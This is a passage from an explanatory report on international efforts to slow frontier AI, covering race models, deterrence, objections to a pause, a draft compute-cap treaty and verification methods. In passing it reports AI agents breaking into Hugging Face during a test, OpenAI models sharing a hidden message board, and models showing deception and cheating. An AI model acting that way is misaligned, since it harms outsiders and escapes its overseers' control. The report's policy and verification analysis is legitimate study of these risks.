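A coalition of democracies could try to widen the lead. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the coalition's members share advanced chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules, and defend each other. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would. The coalition would deal with careless competition among its members, but China could continue outside it.

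Gan's figures suggest that denying chips to a rival may gain less time than expected. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. If most of a rival's progress comes from the leader's ideas, protecting those ideas matters more than blocking hardware.

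The coalition could also make a later agreement easier or harder to reach. A wider technical gap gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But the weaker country has less reason to sign if it expects the agreement to keep it behind, and it may see measures the coalition considers defensive as preparation for an attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, predicts that states will deter one another by threatening sabotage. It reasons that if one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether that country loses control of the system or uses it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the paper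 expects this threat to deter any country from trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and says that it already roughly describes relations between the AI superpowers.

In the two-state example, sabotage is another form of the penalty *F*. It needs no treaty, but a state must first detect the project it wants to sabotage. Both sides must also know which projects would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, whereas frontier AI improves in many small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings, more openness about data centres and building them far from cities. Even so, if a project were well protected against hackers, a rival would have to choose between giving in and using missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race, though they think carefully designed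 deterrence might help.

A government could also prepare for a race without trying to win or slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These preparations are worthwhile under any of the other strategies, but they offer less protection against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

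Agreed limits address both countries' incentives at once, and a pause under them could last longer than either country's lead. Scher and colleagues, who want such an agreement, admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden secret dash for superintelligence, is too easy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements by how much they would improve the chances of the first country to break them. This test is useful because two agreements with the same limit can differ greatly in how quickly a cheater could get ahead.

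Gan adds that breakout gets easier the longer a pause lasts. Because both countries' computing power keeps growing, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six. The leader then has less warning, so it needs more monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring is worth paying for only until about month 19. If the cost were halved, this would extend to about month 32, but if it doubled, the countries would never sign an agreement. They also wouldn't sign at the original cost if the follower had as much computing power as the leader.

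These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. But the problem is serious for the AI Futures Project's own plan, which includes a five-year pause. Growing computing power causes the problem, so the two countries could make a pause last longer by also limiting how many new chips they install, though each would have to give up more.

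## What are the main objections to slowing down, and are they answered?

Some critics would oppose limits on frontier AI even if every country accepted and followed them. They argue that people would die because of the delay, that AI would advance dangerously fast once a pause ended, or that whoever enforced the limits would become too powerful. Others expect careful developers to fall behind careless ones, or think the danger is too speculative to act on.

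### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed argument that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if untreated, though the surgery may kill the patient too.

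Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it also had a probability *x* of killing everybody, it would still raise average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The 97% threshold depends on radical life extension, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

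The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching today with never launching, but most people who want a pause would accept a later launch. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best choice is often to wait some months or a few years. Waiting helps most at a late stage, when developers can study a system that is nearly ready to use. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which allows a well-timed pause but not one lasting decades.

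In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs the deaths that faster progress might prevent against the risk of human extinction. He puts annual deaths at about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would end all these deaths immediately, he argues, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks a few years of safety research could easily lower the risk that much if it is moderately high to begin with.

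Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, and Carlsmith calls ignoring future generations "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom seems to agree at least in part. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter, apparently Bostrom, replies to critics that he would not endorse the paper's ethical stance all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent". At 58, he is closer to the age group that Bostrom expects to gain most from speed, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

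How much a pause would delay medicine also depends on which AI systems it stops. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took thousands of times less computation than training GPT-4, so a cap on the largest training runs would not have affected it. New drugs must also go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds them. A pause is harder to defend in mathematics, because the systems that now prove new theorems are mostly general models from the frontier companies, and newer ones solve problems that earlier ones could not. Mathematicians could keep using today's models, which are already very useful, but a pause would postpone whatever the next ones could prove.

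The economic cost of slowing down may be smaller than it sounds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then develops AI along its original path. Its customers get nothing during those months but lose only about 4% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, because most of that value comes later. The numbers are illustrative and exclude effects on the wider economy, such as a fall in investment.

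Delay would therefore do real harm, mostly to people who are old, ill or poor. That is a strong reason to end a pause once it stops making AI much safer, but a weak reason to oppose one that makes AI safer quickly.

### A jump when the pause ends

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is overhang. If chips and ideas accumulate while large training runs are paused, the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it.

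The size of the possible jump depends on how fast the largest training runs would have grown. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, while Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth for frontier runs.

| Length of pause | Possible jump at fourfold growth a year | Possible jump at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 5 times |
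| 2 years | 16 times | 25 times |
| 5 years | About 1,000 times | About 3,100 times |

Without a pause, the largest run would also be 16 times bigger after two years, so pausing does not make the eventual model larger. But after a pause, developers skip the models in between, and they cannot discover a problem in a model twice the size before they train one 16 times the size. The public also has less time to get used to each new ability.

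The full jump would happen only if companies kept adding chips during the pause. They probably would if only training stopped, since they could use new chips to serve customers and later switch them to training. Limits on new chips would shrink the overhang, and it would also shrink if investors saw less reason to pay for data centres.

A developer must also be free to make the jump all at once. Governments could instead raise the cap in steps, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes they would. If they doubled the cap every three months after a two-year pause, companies would need a year to reach a training run 16 times larger. Companies would need two years to catch up with the available hardware, because the stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

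A pause that ends on a fixed date is more vulnerable. Finke warns that developers who are confident that governments will not renew it could spend the time preparing to speed up. This would have mattered little in the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, because a twofold jump in computation is small compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was probably more than 50-fold.

Limiting new algorithmic ideas is harder than limiting chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so in this model, halving the growth of all computing power for research also halves the growth in task length. If that is right, a limit that covers experiments would also slow algorithmic progress, but a limit on only the largest training runs would let researchers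 keep finding improvements to use once it ended.

Extra chips could even make the restart safer. In Gan's scenario, a company that normally spends half its computing power on making AI more capable could start a year late and follow the same path using only one eighth of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. A company in a hurry would not do this by choice, so a rule would have to require it. Overhang is a serious problem for a long pause that ends suddenly and doesn't limit chips, but governments can avoid most of it by designing the pause differently.

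### If only the careful slow down

In September 2026, reporters asked President Trump about the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it by regulating too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

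A version of this objection should also worry people who care only about safety. If the most careful developers stop, the most powerful systems will belong to those who care least about the risks. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt national security from a pause, which would move work from companies to armed forces, where fewer outsiders could see it.

As the race models show, this is mainly an argument for stopping together rather than alone. Trump's remark also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Stanciuc points out that the call to slow down came from companies that build most of the models the United States is relying on in its race with China. They were not offering to give up their places in the race, since they wanted their rivals to slow down too, but they clearly did not think speed alone would make the country safe.

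An agreement between the United States and China would not fully solve the problem. Carlsmith, who broadly supports restraint, thinks many of its advocates have been too reluctant to admit that it could help authoritarian states. A joint pause gives the weaker side time to catch up, and that side may learn a great deal when the pause ends. An American company can show its methods to an American regulator and expect the regulator to keep them secret. If an international body had to approve the next model, the company would have to assume that anything it showed the inspectors might reach China. This makes it harder for rivals to agree on how either may resume development than to agree to pause.

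A secret project could also catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, with fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. The objection therefore has a fairly good answer for a joint pause of a year or two, but it is much more serious for a pause of five years or more.

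### Who would hold the power?

Licences could protect the companies that already have them, an objection that also applies to Bengio's proposal. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system in which officials approve AI. Under liability, no official can favour one company over another, but it applies only after harm has happened. Karpf has the opposite worry, that the AI industry will end up policing itself.

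A larger fear is that a world authority could concentrate too much power, which Carlsmith considers the most important way that restraint could do more harm than good. Within one country, the regulator that permits or halts AI development does not need to build any AI, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no neutral body that they all trust, so governments may be drawn towards a single shared AI project, or one country may use its military strength to impose limits on the others. Finke notes that a global project could become very powerful compared with any of the states that set it up.

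Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. A ban could persist partly because the people in charge at any given time will mostly be healthy enough to wait. When the launch date arrives, they may postpone it again, and their successors may do the same.

The longer the pause lasts, the more intrusive the authority would have to be. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then after five years a developer would need only about 550 chips to do what took 100,000 at the start. Inspectors who once had to watch a few enormous data centres would have to search ordinary server rooms. To stop the computation needed from falling, they would have to police research. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody is secretly improving algorithms would require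 "extremely scary" surveillance, much scarier than controls on chips.

But leaving AI alone does not keep power dispersed. In an essay in January, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that these companies control the data centres and the best models, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

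Carlsmith suggests dividing an international authority's powers among several independent bodies, making it work in the open, and giving its powers an expiry date. Democracies use all of these methods at home, but nobody has tried them on an institution strong enough to restrain both the United States and China. Until someone has a convincing way to limit such an institution's power, this objection is a good reason to reject a single world AI project or permanent surveillance of researchers, but a much weaker reason to reject counting chips in large data centres for a few years.

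### Is the danger real enough?

Trump also told the reporters that people who wanted a slowdown were "bringing up things that won't happen". He and his allies regard the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

A stronger sceptical argument starts from the fact that no AI system has caused a catastrophe. Much of the alarming behaviour appeared in tests designed to provoke it, and the damage outside the laboratory has been small. To cause human extinction, AI would need abilities that nobody has observed, and everyone's defences would have to fail. The people who give the warnings often have products to sell or institutes to fund. Estimates of the risk also differ so much that they look more like guesses than measurements. The AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in its worked example of a rapid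 takeoff, and Gan repeats the analysis with 25%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10%, while Yann LeCun does not think today's systems pose a catastrophic risk.

Recorded incidents give some support to both sides. Finke cites a database of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. People are clearly using AI to do harm, but most of those cases are not evidence that AI will act against everyone's wishes. Bengio told Transformer in early 2026 that several dangers had been "only theoretical until this year", and that models now showed early signs of deception and cheating. He also pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

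The break-in at Hugging Face, which came after that interview, is the best evidence for loss of control because the agents attacked a target that nobody had given them. Sceptics can no longer reasonably claim that AI agents won't escape a test and attack outsiders, though it is still reasonable to doubt that they could do so on a scale that threatens humanity. But capabilities are improving fast, and sceptics have to explain why the trend would stop before reaching that scale.

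The case for slowing down depends on how large the danger is, so uncertainty about the danger does not settle it. Suppose a year of extra research would remove a fifth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, the year removes 2 percentage points, well above the 0.75 needed to justify the delay in Carlsmith's comparison. If the risk is 1%, the year removes only 0.2 points, and someone who counts only people alive today should oppose the delay.

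Counting future generations changes the result. Carlsmith assumes that other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, carry a 0.1% risk each year of destroying humanity's future. If safe superintelligence would remove those threats, a delay benefits the long-term future when it cuts AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points a year, so the 0.2 points are enough. Two people who agree that the risk is 1% can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause if they differ on how much future generations count.

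Carlsmith uses the same reasoning against some supporters of limits, who want them even if the risk is 1% or less and do not ask how quickly research is reducing that risk. Bengio's statement that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable is open to this criticism, since waiting also has risks.

Carlsmith also asks sceptics what evidence would change their minds, and what they would want to do if it appeared. Anyone who can imagine such evidence has a reason to develop ways of slowing AI before it appears, which is far less burdensome than a pause. So although the uncertainty is a good argument against a long halt today, it is a poor argument against preparing for one.

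### What the extra time is for

A pause can also fail if people don't use the time it gives them. Gan separates two sources of danger: having powerful models in use, which adds some risk every month, and training stronger models, which adds risk with each step. A pause stops the steps but adds months of exposure to the existing models. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, people face the same steps afterwards and gain nothing from the extra exposure. One type of pause that Gan examines would devote all the companies' computing power to customers and none to safety research.

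Supporters of slowing down suggest several uses for the extra time. Amodei wants researchers to study how today's models go wrong, and the public to have a say in how AI is used. Carlsmith's priority is learning to make AI systems safe, and he wants AI to do much of that research once people can trust it to. Finke wants countries to prepare for AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and upheaval such as sudden job losses.

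It is hard to know when this work is done. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None succeeded in all ten test cases, although many succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. Governments could make passing such a test one condition for ending a pause, but companies would then have a reason to train their systems to pass the test instead of fixing the underlying problem.

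Carlsmith doubts that one long pause would solve the problem permanently, and would prefer a check before each new level of capability. Each delay would then address a particular safety question, and development could continue once developers could answer it. This would also reduce the risk of pausing at the wrong time. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and achieves little, people may refuse another when they need it. Waiting too long is also risky, because AI may by then have made it easier to create biological weapons.

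Gan's model estimates how much time might be needed. In its scenario, developing AI that surpasses the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed, and the leading country could take another 12 months before a rival catches up. To keep the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times safer than it would be without their work. This would take about 17 months if they used all of the company's computing power. But nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is, and if it were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 months available.

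## What would an international agreement contain?

An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to settle who joins, what members may no longer do, what happens to a country that cheats, and when the limits end. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write one. The most complete is the 15-article draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its four authors, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it to show how governments could carry out the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

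### Who joins and who decides

The draft aims for worldwide membership, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and they could admit others. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

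Most countries would therefore accept limits without a vote on them. In return, they could own AI chips under supervision, while members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. In a separate post, MIRI's governance team argues that the agreement could work even if some countries didn't join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter dangerous AI development elsewhere. This is plausible as long as training dangerous models takes thousands of advanced chips.

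### The cap on training

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Developers may proceed without telling anyone |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
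| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues say the cap on training compute is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But the cap is about 500 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. People could keep using the models they already had, and most new ones would be weaker.

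The rules for the middle band may cause more trouble than the ban. GPT-3, a model from 2020, would have fallen into this band. An American company training a similar model would have to show its code and data to a Chinese official, who could refuse permission. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data away, but they could still remember what they had read.

An H100 chip running at about 40% of its rated speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and 16 chips would reach it in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 12 days and two years because they assume that developers train with less precise numbers, which makes the same chip faster.

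Under the draft agreement, anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips together without monitoring. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take years to exceed the compute cap. A government with 100,000 chips could exceed it in about seven hours, or in under three on the draft's assumptions. Enforcing the cap at large data centres therefore depends on monitoring how the chips are used.

People might also spread one training run across many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips have slightly more computing power than one cluster of 1,000, although slow connections between them make training harder. The draft therefore restricts research on this kind of distributed training and limits the memory of unmonitored clusters.

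### How the cap wears away

A fixed cap on training computation permits more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is close to the eight-month halving that Carlsmith cites. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier.

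| Years after signing | Computation at signing that a run at the cap now matches | Cap needed to keep ability constant | Largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | Less than 0.1 |

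Governments could keep lowering the cap, but after three years they would have to monitor single chips, and after five years good gaming computers.

Threefold is also the low end of the estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which range from 3 to 60 times a year. A run at the cap would match Grok 4 after almost six years at the slow rate, or about 18 months at the fast rate. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

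### Restrictions on research

Because of this erosion, the draft restricts research as well as training. Members would restrict research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. No one could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, could continue.

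Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computation alone would fail. The arithmetic supports them if the halt must last many years. For a halt of a year or two, governments might reasonably accept some weakening of the limit to avoid restricting research.

It is hard to define which AI research a ban should cover, since a better way to train a model of proteins may also help someone train a language model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but deliberately leaves open its scope, which researchers would need to know before they could comply.

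Few people can do this work, which makes a ban more feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

The draft allows members to let people run existing models freely, based on the view in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. A year later, AI was already speeding up the work of building its successors, as Amodei pointed out in his first essay. An agreement signed now would probably need to control some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

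Restricting the use of an existing model is much harder than restricting training. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Even if a country deleted the model, it could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

### Control of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of any such agreement into three tasks for governments: stopping anyone from acquiring computing power outside government control, finding the computing power already outside it, and keeping the rest from leaving it.

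Under the draft, members would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and the council could limit how many chips factories make each year. Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run permitted models, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

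The second task is the hardest. The draft's appendix allows up to two years for tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which makes the 120-day deadline look unrealistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could train a forbidden model in hours.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

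A country that suspects another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the council found the answer unsatisfactory, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

The draft permits a country to take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members as a last resort. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The country would have to state its targets publicly and say what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these measures because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

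The draft's weak point is that its council must reach consensus before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected secret site. Inspectors would already be inside declared data centres, but China and the United States could each block a surprise inspection on their own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on the threat of force against a nuclear power. The draft would therefore work better against smaller countries than against China and the United States, which matter most.

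A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its monitored clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. For the United States, this would mean losing its AI industry. Governments that thought they might want to leave would hesitate to sign, and a government determined to leave would probably ignore this requirement anyway.

### Getting there, and getting out

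Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would also begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would come in the fourth. After that, countries would work on making superintelligence safe, and finally build it.

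Arms control has often grown in steps like these, but this route would not stop a training run until the third or fourth stage. Barnett considers some developments almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, whereas a government that refuses inspections can still change its mind. A slow start could therefore do more harm here than in most diplomacy.

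The draft agreement has no end date. The paper suggests that members might lift the limits once researchers had spent several years building a record of solving alignment problems and had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. It also suggests requiring strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The articles of the agreement contain no such test. Permanently raising the cap requires consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the whole world under it for decades.

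Finke studies this problem for a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. None of the past treaties Finke surveys defines a goal that, once met, would end the treaty. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

When to relax a cap depends on why countries agreed to it. Governments that feared loss of control might want researchers to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, or to prove mathematically that it is very unlikely to cause harm. Those that feared misuse would want safeguards that withstand determined attackers, and those worried about mass unemployment would want plans for dealing with it. If the United States signed for one reason and China for another, they could agree on the cap but disagree about when to relax it.

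Finke also compares the conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily members can check them, and how much freedom they leave each government. A fixed date is easy to check but tracks the danger poorly. A period without serious incidents is weak evidence, since weaker models may behave well even if stronger ones would not. Progress in safety research and preparation tracks the danger best but is harder to measure.

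Finke recommends imposing the cap first and working out the conditions for lifting it while it is in force, because nobody can yet write good ones. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would then need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave sooner with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members may need to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

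Finke's plan differs from the MIRI draft mainly in that its limits eventually lapse if members disagree, while the draft's stay in place. A government that wanted to race again could therefore reject every condition. But governments are more likely to sign an agreement they can get out of. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under the cap through better algorithms and data. If nobody restricted research, after five years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models equivalent to one trained with about half of Grok 4's compute.

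The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, lets AI advance further before the pause. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Researchers would work in the open instead of stopping. Plan A calls this a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, unless a secret project defeated it first. A critique titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but has no procedures for making decisions. Somebody would still have to judge in 2040 whether it was safe to continue.

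### Lighter designs

Governments could agree to much less. The table gives a rough idea of what five designs would have achieved if each had taken effect in November 2025 and companies had obeyed it.

| Design | What it could have stopped in 2026 | What would have continued |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed red lines | Deliberate use of AI for the forbidden purposes | Training of new models, and accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face |
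| Mutual recognition of tests | Release of a model that failed an approved test | Training and use inside companies |
| Inspection agency | Nothing by itself, though inspectors might have found OpenAI's problems earlier | All development, unless states had also agreed on a limit |
| Joint research project | Nothing, if companies could still compete with it | The race between companies |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Most new frontier models, probably including the agents that broke into Hugging Face | Use and misuse of older models |

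Red lines are the easiest terms to agree on and correspond to the first of Amodei's three levels. They deter deliberate acts, but nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. A ban on AI agents breaking into other people's computers would have made it clear that OpenAI had broken a rule and might have made the company more careful, but it could not have guaranteed that the agents complied.

A ban on cyberattacks would not have stopped Anthropic from building Claude Mythos either, since the company used it for defence. Finke mentions a stricter kind of red line that would forbid any system *able* to copy itself or carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. This could have covered Mythos, but nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that developers cannot get around.

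Under mutual recognition, countries accept the results when an approved tester in another country has examined a model, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Developers don't have to repeat tests, and they can keep their methods secret from foreign rivals because only the results need to cross the border. But developers would choose the most lenient tester unless countries first agreed on minimum standards. Those standards would also have to cover the security of the tests, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during one.

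An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor compliance with a limit, but states would have to agree on the limit first. Its inspectors might have noticed the message board that OpenAI's models shared for months, if they could examine training as well as count chips. Under the nuclear model, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections in return for using nuclear material, but the recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept the same inspections. Those two are the countries an AI agency would most need to inspect. AI would also be harder to measure than uranium, because better algorithms let the same chip do more each year.

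A joint project could mean developing frontier AI together or only studying how to make it safe. Joint development would end the race only if governments also restrained everyone outside the project. Even then, an accident like the one at OpenAI would be possible, because a shared laboratory can also make mistakes in testing.

Joint safety research requires much less of countries, and it could help a stronger agreement last. In Gan's example, a pause stays worthwhile until about month 25 instead of month 19 if both sides do verified safety research. Countries could start this research before agreeing on any limit, but it would not have delayed any model in 2026.

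## How could states check that others comply?

A government is unlikely to stop its own companies from training frontier models if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped too. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that without verification, states may be unable to reach deals that both sides would like. Even a modest chance of getting caught can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough, so the checks don't have to be perfect. But they must work against a government that is trying hard to defeat them.

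Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars on secret AI development and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take over eight years. A domestic regulator faces a much easier test, because a company may give up on a training method that costs three times as much, while a government that expects a decisive advantage could pay the extra cost.

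Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared chips are used as their owners say and making sure that nobody has undeclared chips. Most methods help with only one of these tasks. The methods also differ greatly in readiness, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the hardware mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. The times in the table are rough and are counted from the start of a serious effort.

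| Method | What it can reveal | When it could be ready | What the inspected state gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Now, for sites of about 10,000 chips or more | Where its sites are and how much power they use |
| Tracking chips | Chips that go missing on the way from factory to site | A register within a year, remote location checks in 2 to 4 years | Who owns the chips and where they are |
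| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place or switched off | Now | The layout and equipment of its data centres |
| Records and sensors | Work that differs from what the owner declared | After a few years of development | Possibly code and model weights |
| Devices beside or inside chips | Forbidden work on the chip itself | 2 to 3 years beside the chip, 5.5 to 8 years inside it | Potentially everything the chip does |
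| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Now | Whatever its staff know |

### Looking from outside

Satellites are the least intrusive method because using them requires nobody's permission. Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

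Electricity records have the same limit. A large data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A group of 100 chips uses too little power to stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors also need the electricity company to share its records, and a government could refuse to allow this.

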